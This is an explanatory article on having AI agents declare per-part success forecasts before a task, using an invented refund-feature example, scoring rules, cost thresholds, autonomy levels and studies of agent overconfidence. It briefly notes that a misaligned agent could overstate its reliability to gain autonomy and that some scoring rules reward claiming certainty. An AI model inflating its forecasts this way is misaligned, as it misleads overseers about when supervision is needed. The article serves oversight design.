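# Having AI agents declare in advance what they can do alone, under supervision, or not at all

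## What an advance declaration of reliability is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can edit files, run commands and use websites as well as answer questions. Before an agent starts a task, the person assigning it can ask the agent for a declaration, or reliability map. The agent divides the task into parts and gives each part a forecast of success, which is its estimated probability of completing the part correctly, and one of three labels. *Alone* means the agent does the part unwatched, *supervised* means it works while a person checks or can step in, and *handed over* means it leaves the part to a person.

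Take an invented online shop that refunds only whole orders and wants to start refunding single items. Its software team asks a coding agent for a declaration. The agent reads the code, changes nothing, and returns this:

| Part | Forecast of success | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a refund field to the order form | 97% | alone |
| Write tests for the existing refund code | 95% | alone |
| Calculate the refund, with tax and discounts | 80% | supervised |
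| Connect to the payment company's refund service | 70% | supervised |
| Convert two years of old refund records | 60% | supervised |
| Settle how to book refunds in foreign currencies | 30% | handed over |

Success means the part passes the team's tests and a reviewer finds nothing to correct. The team chose the cut-offs for the labels before asking for forecasts: alone from 90% upwards, supervised from 50% up to 90%, and handed over below 50%. The 90% cut-off is the team's approval rule, which turns a forecast into permission to work alone. A team with more to lose from a bad refund would set it higher.

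### Plans, permissions, reviews and requests for help

Coding agents already produce plans, which look much like the table above without its middle column. Without that column, a plan lists what the agent intends to do but gives no estimate to compare with the result if a step goes wrong. *Human Tool* (2026), a framework for sharing work between people and agents, comes closer to a declaration. Its prompt instructs the agent to break a task down and mark each subtask "AI execution" or "User participation" in advance. But these labels don't include forecasts, so when a step marked for the AI fails, nobody can tell whether the agent had judged it nearly certain to succeed or as likely to fail as to succeed.

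Permissions come from a person and concern what the agent may do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, calls the limits people set before they delegate "a priori control". One developer kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Permission and reliability don't always match. The shop's agent may have full access to the refund records but only a 60% chance of converting them correctly. It may also be almost certain to succeed at a task the team would never let it do.

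Confidence in a finished answer comes too late to serve as an advance declaration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who needs a fault in a login service fixed. An agent that has only read the code puts the chance of success at 72%. A second agent, watching the work in progress, puts it at 78%, and a third, reviewing the completed fix, puts it at 92%, but the fix fails. Only the first estimate was available while the engineer could still give the job to somebody else.

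Agents also stop midway and ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and classifies why it stopped. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while missing passwords or access made up 12% and requests for approval 11%. Few of these stops have much to do with how likely the agent is to fail. However, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments. A request for help also arrives when the change is already partly made, and the person who could answer may be busy.

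### Scoring the forecasts

Because a declaration contains probabilities, anyone who later learns the outcomes can score it. Suppose the shop's team lets the agent attempt all six parts in a copy of the shop's code, including the part the agent had handed over. The agent fails at the payment connection and the currency rules and succeeds at the other four parts.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The squared gap is (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009 for the order form and (0 − 0.70)² = 0.49 for the payment connection, which is more than the other five parts combined. The average over all six parts is 0.13. Lower scores are better, and an agent that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

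Discrimination is the ability to tell the parts that will succeed from those that will fail. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a part that succeeds had a higher forecast than one that fails. The four successes and two failures make eight pairs, and in seven of them the part that succeeded had the higher forecast. In the other pair, the record conversion succeeded with a forecast of 60%, while the payment connection failed with a forecast of 70%. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it would be the same if the agent had halved every number.

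Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, and does not imply intent to mislead. The six forecasts average 72% and 67% of the parts succeeded, so the agent was overconfident by 5 points. With one more success, it would have been underconfident by 11 points, so six outcomes are weak evidence either way.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, can only be checked over many cases. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains it with weather forecasts, where the idea began. Over many days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them, so a single dry day does not refute the forecast. The paper reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low.

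Expected calibration error summarizes such a table in one number. The forecasts are sorted into groups, and the gaps between average forecast and success rate in each group are averaged, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent gives 90% to a hundred parts, of which 80 succeed, and 60% to another hundred, of which 58 succeed. The gaps are 10 points and 2 points, so the expected calibration error is 6 points, or 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how one groups the forecasts.

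The scoring method can also affect what an agent should report to get a good score. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability, a definition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is *p* and the agent reports *q*, its expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With a true chance of 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 90%. If the score is instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected score is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%, so an agent that wanted a good score should claim certainty.

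None of these measures will do on its own. Imagine two agents that each face a hundred parts, of which 60 succeed:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | 60% for every part | 99% for the 60 that succeed, 91% for the 40 that fail |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 36 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Agent A always states its base rate, the share of such parts that it completes. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the team, because under the shop's cut-offs a person would have to supervise all hundred parts, which the team could have decided without asking. Agent B sorts the parts without a mistake, but under the same cut-offs it would do all hundred alone and fail at 40 of them.

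In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) breaks the expected score under a proper rule into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. (Discrimination here is a quantity in units of the score, not the AUROC.) Agent A's 0.24 is all uncertainty. Agent B's discrimination cancels the uncertainty, so its 0.33 is all miscalibration. B has the worse score but is much more useful, because its fault can be corrected. Once the team notices that "91%" from B means failure, it can read B's forecasts correctly. Relabelling A's forecasts would add no information, because they are all 60%.

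Optimizing only for calibration can greatly reduce accuracy. Resin re-examined a published method for correcting image classifiers' forecasts, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar past forecasts. On a set of images in 100 categories, the method cut miscalibration by about 90% but lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%, a loss that the original study's calibration measure did not detect. Agents' forecasts can be both miscalibrated and poor at distinguishing between tasks. In the coding trials by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasts Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave before starting work averaged 99%, which was far above its success rate and left almost no room for them to differ between tasks.

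### From delivery robots to coding agents

Roboticists asked for self-assessments of this kind before language models could give them. Early work on "machine self-confidence", around 2015, relied on human experts to assign a robot's confidence by hand for each situation it might meet. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, have the robot compute it instead, from the same machinery that it uses to plan. (A neighbouring line of work, on competence-aware systems, has robots learn from human feedback how much autonomy to take.)

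Their framework breaks confidence into five factors. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a longer account, phrases them as questions. Did the robot understand what the user wants? Does its model of the world match the world? Is its planning method good enough for this problem? Are the outcomes it expects acceptable? How well has it done on similar tasks? The running example is a truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A human supervisor cannot steer the truck and does not know how its software works, but can cancel the delivery before it starts.

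To judge the expected outcomes, the truck works out the range of results its plan might produce and compares how far they rise above the minimum the user would accept with how far they fall below it. It reports the balance on a scale such as −1 to +1. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a simulation in which 255 paid participants each decided, for 40 delivery jobs, whether to send the truck. Those who saw its self-confidence reports scored clearly higher than those who did not, and took about as long to decide. This is decent evidence that people can use a declaration. It is weaker evidence that a machine can produce a good one, because the work had so far covered only two of the five factors and assumed the others were ideal, for example that the truck's model of the roads and the gang was correct. A coding agent has no explicit model of the shop's software to calculate its odds from. A score between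 −1 and +1 is also not a probability, so one cannot check its calibration as it stands.

Research on language models added probabilities to these declarations. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two of them. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already written being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before proposing any answer, to answering a question correctly. To train P(IK), the researchers drew 30 answers from the model to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The resulting forecasts responded sensibly to added information. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, and this rose to 78% when the model was also given an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

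The forecasts were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, though. A model trained only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a test of completing passages from stories, where it gave low forecasts to everything. The researchers also worried that P(IK) might mostly measure how hard a question is for anybody, rather than what the model itself knows. To test this, they compared two models with the same design but different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's forecasts averaged 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right, and B's forecasts showed a similar tilt the other way. The forecasts therefore reflected some self-knowledge, amounting to about six percentage points. The models were small by today's standards and the figures are dated, but the same doubt applies to declarations,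 because if an agent's forecast is mostly a judgement of difficulty, somebody else could supply it.

Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK), which covers the recall of a fact, to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". P(IS) covers a whole chain of searches, edits and test runs, any of which can go wrong. Formally, it is the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time of the forecast. Before the work begins, that information is the task description and the code, which the forecasting agent may read but not run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) extends this by having the agent state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. In an advance declaration, the agent estimates P(IS) for each part of the task before starting.

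### Why ask the agent, and why not

The main reason to ask agents for an advance declaration is that human attention is scarce. An agent can take hundreds of actions on one task, and people do not stay alert through hundreds of approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company had an outside firm insert one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so people may do better at their own jobs, though the decline over a session is harder to explain this way.

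By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans and single commands differ in many ways, and a user may reject a plan out of taste, but the gap is consistent with people reading one document at the start more carefully than the eightieth prompt. A declaration is also a single document at the start, and it would direct the shop's reviewers to the tax calculation and the payment connection and let them ignore the order form. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that users tend to specify the result they want far more clearly than who makes which decisions along the way, and that passing a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks the context or time to make it. A declaration gives that person advance notice of the decisions they will need to make.

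Whether to ask the agent first also depends on how serious a failure would be. A wrong refund calculation that goes live takes money from the shop or its customers. But Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions to be irreversible. When a failed attempt is easy to spot and undo, the team might as well let the agent try.

A declaration also records the agent's forecast before the work begins. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that handing work to agents requires matching tasks to capabilities, along with clear roles and verifiable results. The recorded forecast lets the team check how well this matching was done. Nobody can change the 70% forecast for the payment connection after the connection breaks, and after a few hundred parts the team has enough records to compute every measure above.

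In the main alternative, developers decide how much autonomy an agent has, without relying on the agent's own assessment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this decision as separate from what the agent is capable of, so the same agent could handle the same request at any of five levels. The levels are defined by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

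Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to keep developers to the level they announce. An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, tools and environment. A change to any of these would require renewal. They also sketch a way to find a suitable level. The agent first attempts a set of test tasks with no help, and a user then becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the required success rate.

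Unlike a declaration, a certificate works even if the agent doesn't know how reliable it is or has reasons to misstate it. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of inattentive users to gain more autonomy, and an agent that forecasts its own reliability could easily do so by overstating it. But a certificate is coarse. It applies to an agent in a setting, so the shop's six parts all fall under the same one. At the approver level, the agent would convert the old records with nobody watching, while at the collaborator level a person would have to sit through the writing of routine tests.

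The levels also depend on the agent's self-knowledge. In Feng and colleagues' example, the collaborator splits the work sensibly if already familiar with the agent's strengths and weaknesses. The approver relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. A team could combine the two approaches by setting a ceiling from outside and letting the agent's forecasts sort the parts beneath it. Whether the forecasts are worth the trouble depends on how well they sort the parts, and the team does not need them if the shop's own records of past jobs would put the six parts in the same order.

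## Dividing the task and choosing a label for each part

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing whether the part succeeded, so how to divide a task depends on what people can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which whoever assigns the work delegates a part only if they can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they keep splitting the part until every piece matches a check they have, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating platforms that host personal agents, says the plan must settle in advance both how to do the work and what will show that it is complete.

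The check should also cover damage elsewhere. *DelegateEval* mentions AppWorld, a set of test tasks for agents, which afterwards inspects the applications for both the requested result and changes nobody asked for. At the online shop, the refund calculation succeeds only if single-item refunds are correct and whole-order refunds remain correct.

Splitting a part doesn't always make all of it testable. The shop's team has no test for "settle how to book refunds in foreign currencies". The team can split it into listing the accounting rules that apply, choosing one, and writing the code for it. A reviewer can check the list and test the code, but choosing the rule remains a judgement even after further splitting, so the team gives that choice to a person.

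### Parts that are too coarse or too fine

A forecast for a large part of a task doesn't show which pieces of it the agent can do. Suppose the team had asked for one forecast for the whole job. If the six parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their forecasts, about 9%. The team would then give the whole job to a person, including an order form that the agent has a 97% chance of getting right.

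Agents also do worse on longer tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) counted the steps in agents' recorded attempts at tasks from 43 benchmarks, grouping actions such as mouse clicks into goals such as changing a slide's layout. Success rates dropped sharply as the number of steps grew, even in software engineering, where agents do best. They define an agent's autonomy as the largest number of steps at which it still reaches a chosen success rate, and they advise splitting anything longer. With a target of 80%, a user who wants a whole reinforcement-learning algorithm should assign smaller pieces, such as the loop that collects the training data. The step count is a rough measure of difficulty. A language model comparing tasks at neighbouring counts judged the longer one more complex in 82.6% of the pairs.

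Splitting a task lets a person check each piece before the agent builds the next one on it, and take over only the pieces the agent is likely to get wrong. Splitting does not in itself make the job easier, because all the pieces still have to work.

Dividing a task into very small parts adds work, because each part needs a forecast and a check, and perhaps a reviewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a "complexity floor", below which specifying and verifying a short, predictable, low-stakes task costs more than the task is worth. If supervising a part costs $20 whatever its size, and a person could write the whole refund calculation for $80, then supervising five parts costs $100, which is more than having the person write it. The forecasts would also be less informative, since the agent would probably give every part 98% or 99%. And a few lines of code are often right or wrong only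 in combination with other lines, so nobody can check them separately.

Errors can also arise between parts. The order form might pass its tests while sending amounts in dollars, and the calculation might pass its tests while expecting cents. One of the parts therefore has to include checking that they work together. The shop's team puts this check in the payment connection, which succeeds only if a test refund travels from the form to the payment company and arrives with the right amount.

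A task can usually be divided in several ways. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests drawing up more than one division, getting estimates of success, cost and duration for each, and keeping the rejected ones in case circumstances change.

### Deriving the thresholds

Once the team has settled on the parts, it can work out the labels from costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent completes a part correctly and *L* the loss if it fails and nobody catches the failure. Supervision costs *s* and catches a share *d* of failures. Having a person do the part costs *h*. Assume for now that a caught failure costs nothing further and that the person gets the part right. The expected costs are:

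| Label | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| alone | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| supervised | *s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* |
| handed over | *h* |

Compared with working alone, supervision adds *s* and removes the loss from the failures it catches, which averages (1 − *p*)*dL*. Working alone is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*dL* is less than *s*, which means

*p* > 1 − *s*/(*dL*).

Supervision is cheaper than handing the part over when *s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* is less than *h*, which means

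*p* > 1 − (*h* − *s*)/((1 − *d*)*L*).

Suppose an uncaught failure costs the shop $1,000, supervising a part costs $20 and catches 80% of failures, and a developer would do the part for $80. The threshold for working alone is then 1 − 20/800, or 97.5%, and the threshold for supervision is 1 − 60/200, or 70%. Applied to the agent's declaration, these costs give:

| Part | Forecast | Cost alone | Cost supervised | Cost handed over | Label |
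| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order form | 97% | $30 | $26 | $80 | supervised |
| Tests for existing code | 95% | $50 | $30 | $80 | supervised |
| Refund calculation | 80% | $200 | $60 | $80 | supervised |
| Payment connection | 70% | $300 | $80 | $80 | supervised |
| Old refund records | 60% | $400 | $100 | $80 | handed over |
| Foreign currencies | 30% | $700 | $160 | $80 | handed over |

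The payment connection sits exactly on the 70% threshold, so the team could equally well hand it over. No part qualifies for working alone, although the order form comes close, and letting the agent do it alone would cost only $4 more on average. A wrong label costs more the further the part is from the threshold. If the agent forecasts 98% for a part and the true chance is 85%, the part goes unwatched, at an expected cost of $150 instead of $50 under supervision. The thresholds give the right labels only if the forecasts are accurate, so the team may have to correct the forecasts first.

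*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set thresholds in the same way for LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment and, depending on the result, did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. Here *p* is instead the chance that the agent does the work correctly, but the calculation has the same form. The thresholds could also change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to somebody deep in other work, so LookOut should then need a higher probability before acting.

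LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observes that anyone who does this implicitly assumes some set of costs. Those assumptions can be inconsistent, as they are for the shop's original cut-offs of 90% and 50%. With the same values for *s*, *d* and *h*, the 90% cut-off for working alone is right if an uncaught failure costs $250, but the 50% cut-off for supervision is right if it costs $600, so no single loss justifies both.

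Caught failures cost money, though the thresholds so far assume for simplicity that they don't. If a developer has to redo the part for $80 each time a failure is caught, the threshold for supervision rises from 70% to about 77%, while the threshold for working alone hardly changes.

The value of *d* matters more. When the forecast makes working alone and handing over cost the same, the expected loss from working alone is *h*. Supervision would remove a share *d* of that loss, so it is worth paying for only if *s* is less than *dh*, which is $64 in the example. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. If a reviewer did no better, *dh* would fall to about $11, and spending $20 on supervision would never be worthwhile. The agent should then work alone when its forecast is above 92% (1 − *h*/*L*) and hand over everything else. Reviewing a finished part with tests is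 probably easier than spotting one bad command among dozens, but a team that has never measured *d* shouldn't assume it is 80%. The team can measure it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

### When many parts have to work

A job can be fairly likely to go wrong even when each part is very likely to succeed. If ten independent parts each have a 97.5% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 78% of the time (0.975 to the tenth power). For the whole job to have a 97.5% chance, each part would need about a 99.75% chance.

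The thresholds still hold as long as the losses simply add up. Ten unsupervised parts, each with a 97.5% chance of success, lose $250 on average, and supervising them all would cost the same. But if one failure spoils the other nine parts, its *L* has to include their value, and both thresholds rise. When one part builds on another, its forecast should also assume that the earlier part is correct. The payment connection's 70% should be its chance of success given a correct refund calculation, because otherwise an error in the calculation counts twice.

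Failures within one job are often correlated, because a single misunderstanding can affect several parts. If the agent wrongly believes that a discount is always shared equally among the items in an order, it will get both the form and the calculation wrong. In the extreme case, where all ten parts succeed or fail together, the average loss is still $250 and the chance of a flawless job rises from 78% to 97.5%. But there is now a 2.5% chance of losing $10,000 at once, which is practically impossible when the parts are independent. A shop that could survive losing $1,000 but not $10,000 should therefore supervise some parts that meet the threshold for working alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes a related point about economies of agents, where too little variety in who does the work makes failures more correlated and may let them cascade.

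Correlation also weakens supervision. If the agent writes the tests for its own calculation, tests based on the same misunderstanding will pass, and a reviewer who relies on them will miss the error. A person can help catch such errors by working out the expected refunds for a few real orders before the agent starts.

### When the forecast should not decide the label

A high forecast of success isn't enough to choose a label if the agent's mistakes are hard to undo or detect, or if the decision belongs to somebody else.

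Reversibility lowers *L*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* contrasts drafting an email with sending it, deleting a database or making a financial trade, and argues for much stricter limits on actions that cannot be undone. If the shop has the agent convert a copy of the old refund records and keeps the originals untouched, a failure might cost $100 instead of $1,000. Supervising the conversion would then have an expected cost of $28, compared with $80 for a developer, so the agent should attempt it despite the 60% forecast. This depends on somebody noticing a failure while the originals still exist.

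When work is hard to check, *d* is lower and nobody will find out whether the forecast was accurate. The formula doesn't include authority. The shop's accountant is responsible for how the company books foreign refunds, and would be even if the agent's forecast were 99%.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, combines such considerations in a decision matrix. The team rates each kind of task by how well defined it is, how easy the result is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on it before. The ratings place the task in one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work with help from the AI. In Tier 2, the AI does it and a person reviews everything before delivery. In Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%, and in Tier 4 they handle only exceptions and periodic audits. Tiers 3 and 4 roughly correspond to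 *alone*, Tier 2 to *supervised*, and Tier 1 and "no AI" to *handed over*.

| Task and the AI's record on it | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, fairly easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
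| Fairly well defined, fairly easy to verify, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Fairly well defined, fairly easy to verify, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | no AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | no AI |
| Unproven record | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | no AI |

The matrix doesn't use the agent's own forecast. When an error would be serious, the task can reach only Tier 2, even if its other ratings are perfect. The threshold formula is more permissive in principle. With *L* at $100,000, it would let the agent work alone if its chance of success were above 99.975%. But a team would need thousands of outcomes to tell such an agent from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, so a flat rule makes more sense for serious errors than a very high threshold. A task that is hard to verify stays in Tier 1 however good the AI's record seems, presumably because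 nobody could have verified the record either.

A record improves only through work at lower tiers, so an AI new to a kind of task starts as unproven whatever its general abilities. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a task moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it. Bara also has teams do some work without AI so that reviewers stay in practice. (When Bara calls delegation "reversible", it means that a person can take the work back. Whether anyone can undo the effects comes in only through the rating for consequences.)

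Bara has not tested HAIF in the field, and its numbers are reasoned guesses. The matrix also omits some combinations, such as a well-defined, easily verified task on which the AI's record is only emerging. In Bara's fictional example, the team puts user documentation in Tier 2, although the nearest row of the matrix gives Tier 1, and moves it down after the results need heavy revision.

### Learning the level from a person's responses

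HAIF teams reconsider their tiers at regular meetings, whereas a competence-aware system adjusts its own level of autonomy using a person's responses. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) defines four levels: no autonomy, where a person performs the action; verified autonomy, where the system needs approval before each action; supervised autonomy, where it acts while a person watches and can override it; and unsupervised autonomy, where it acts with no person involved. The system chooses a level for each action, while Feng and colleagues' five levels apply to an agent as a whole.

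It does so by planning how to reach its goal with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for using the person's time. In one later simulation of a self-driving car, the penalty was 10 units when the person took the wheel, 2 when they approved an action and 1 when they supervised one. To compare the levels, the system has to predict how often the person will approve, refuse or override an action in a given situation. It starts with no information about the person's responses and updates its estimates after each one.

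Basich and colleagues define a system's *competence* as the best level for it to use, given perfect knowledge of the person's responses. Competence differs from *p* because it depends on what the person permits as well as on what the machine can do. They acknowledge that a system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. Relying on the person's judgment is reasonable when that person is a trained safety driver, but risky when they are supervising a coding agent. Claude Code's users approve almost every permission prompt, so a system that learned from their approvals would estimate that it needed hardly any supervision.

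The safeguard is gated exploration. From time to time the system considers a neighbouring level of autonomy, favouring those it expects to be more efficient. If the person has already allowed that level in the current situation, the system can use it. Otherwise it must ask, and it adds the level to its permitted set only if the person agrees. For example, a car that is rarely overridden when overtaking in daylight and light traffic might ask to overtake unsupervised in those conditions only. A short proof shows that a system that starts with acceptable permissions will never use a level the person would not allow. This does not rule out accidents, because a person can allow something dangerous.

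Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation. A delivery robot had to cross a campus with busy crosswalks and doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. On a fixed route, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions at the start. By the 150th delivery it no longer asked, did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to the person. By then, after about 275 responses from the person, it was using the most efficient level in nearly every situation it could still reach. With random routes, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to reach that point across the whole campus. A simulated car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane got almost 90% of situations right with fewer than 60 responses.

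In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) varied how consistent the simulated person was. The car learned the optimal levels of autonomy in every case, but a person who was 80% consistent had to give about twice as many responses as one who was 90% or 100% consistent. The car also changed its routes to avoid a busy town centre where it would have needed more help. A coding agent could similarly choose an approach that leaves less for people to check.

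The system provably reaches the optimal level in every situation only if the person's responses are largely consistent and follow fixed probabilities, the system keeps meeting every situation, and the person is willing to allow every level between the starting level and the optimal one. If the shop's team would let an agent edit order forms unwatched but has nobody free to supervise it, the agent can never move from verified to unsupervised autonomy. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that people change their responses as they get to know a system. They expect the responses to settle as long as the system's abilities stay the same, but a coding agent's abilities change whenever its developer replaces the underlying model.

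Feedback also stops at the top level. In the obstacle experiment, the car ended up acting only unsupervised and then learned nothing more from the person. If conditions changed, it would receive no overrides to move it back to a lower level. HAIF's sampling and audits in Tiers 3 and 4 are meant to provide the missing feedback.

Categories that are too coarse also cause trouble here. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that recognizes closed doors but not their size. If the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one, the robot sees half approvals and half refusals, and can't tell when to ask. To fix this, the robot can look for situations where the responses seem random and add whichever feature best explains them. On random deliveries, a robot that added features this way found the optimal level of autonomy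 in nearly all situations, while the standard version improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, it never learned that visibility mattered at crosswalks, because it only used one crosswalk.

This problem is worse for a shop that adds single-item refunds only once, because it cannot collect hundreds of responses to the same six parts. It has to rely on forecasts for at least some of its labels.

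## How well agents forecast their own success

Before starting a task, agents usually overestimate their chance of completing it, often by 30 percentage points or more. They do better than random guessing at predicting which tasks they will complete, but in some studies only barely. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where tests can determine whether the work succeeded.

### Short coding tasks

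Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to forecast their success on the 1,140 short Python problems in BigCodeBench, a public coding benchmark. They showed each model a problem, told it not to solve it, warned that failing after predicting success would be a serious mistake, and asked only for a percentage. The model then tried to solve the problem in a separate conversation. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families, and the newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could use it to solve the problem before giving its forecast.

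Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. Barkan and colleagues found no trend toward better forecasts among newer and more capable Llama and GPT models, though they had expected one. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and ranking, as measured by AUROC, appeared to improve. Most Claude models still ranked the problems less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

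In *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, a 2025 companion post, the same researchers work out what forecasts like these are worth. Suppose each problem is a contract that pays $1 for a correct solution and costs $1 for a wrong one, and the model can solve half of the problems. The average profit per contract is then

0.5 × (share of solvable problems accepted) − 0.5 × (share of unsolvable problems accepted).

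A model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract, and one that accepted everything or chose at random would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 also earned nothing when the researchers used its forecasts unadjusted. Its overconfident forecasts made every contract look profitable, so it accepted them all and failed at half. With the cut-off that worked best on its actual results, it earned about 10 cents per contract. At that cut-off, the share of solvable problems it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share of unsolvable ones.

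Even the best cut-off helped only when the share of solvable problems was neither very high nor very low. If an agent succeeds at nearly every order form the shop gives it, forecasts this weak will not identify the rare failures, and the team does just as well relying on the base rate.

### Contracts that penalise failure

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues let the models decide for themselves which contracts to accept. Each model received nine offers in a row and earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, it stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it attempted the problem and then learned the result. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, and the researchers told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

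The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can form 512 (2^9) sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, and each model went through all of them. (GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 appeared later, so they got a slightly modified set.) At every position, half of the contracts across these sequences were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even.

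Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it went on, reached the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and earned more as a result. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than all of them. No model fully corrected itself, and at the ninth contract every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

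The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more contracts. Their AUROCs rose only slightly. Declining contracts can raise earnings because an agent that accepts everything makes no use of its ranking. Suppose an agent can solve five of ten contracts, and it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts all ten, it breaks even. If it accepts only the five with the highest forecasts and can solve three of those, it makes $1 with the same ranking.

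Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions were rational given the forecasts. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and looked in each group for a forecast cut-off above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

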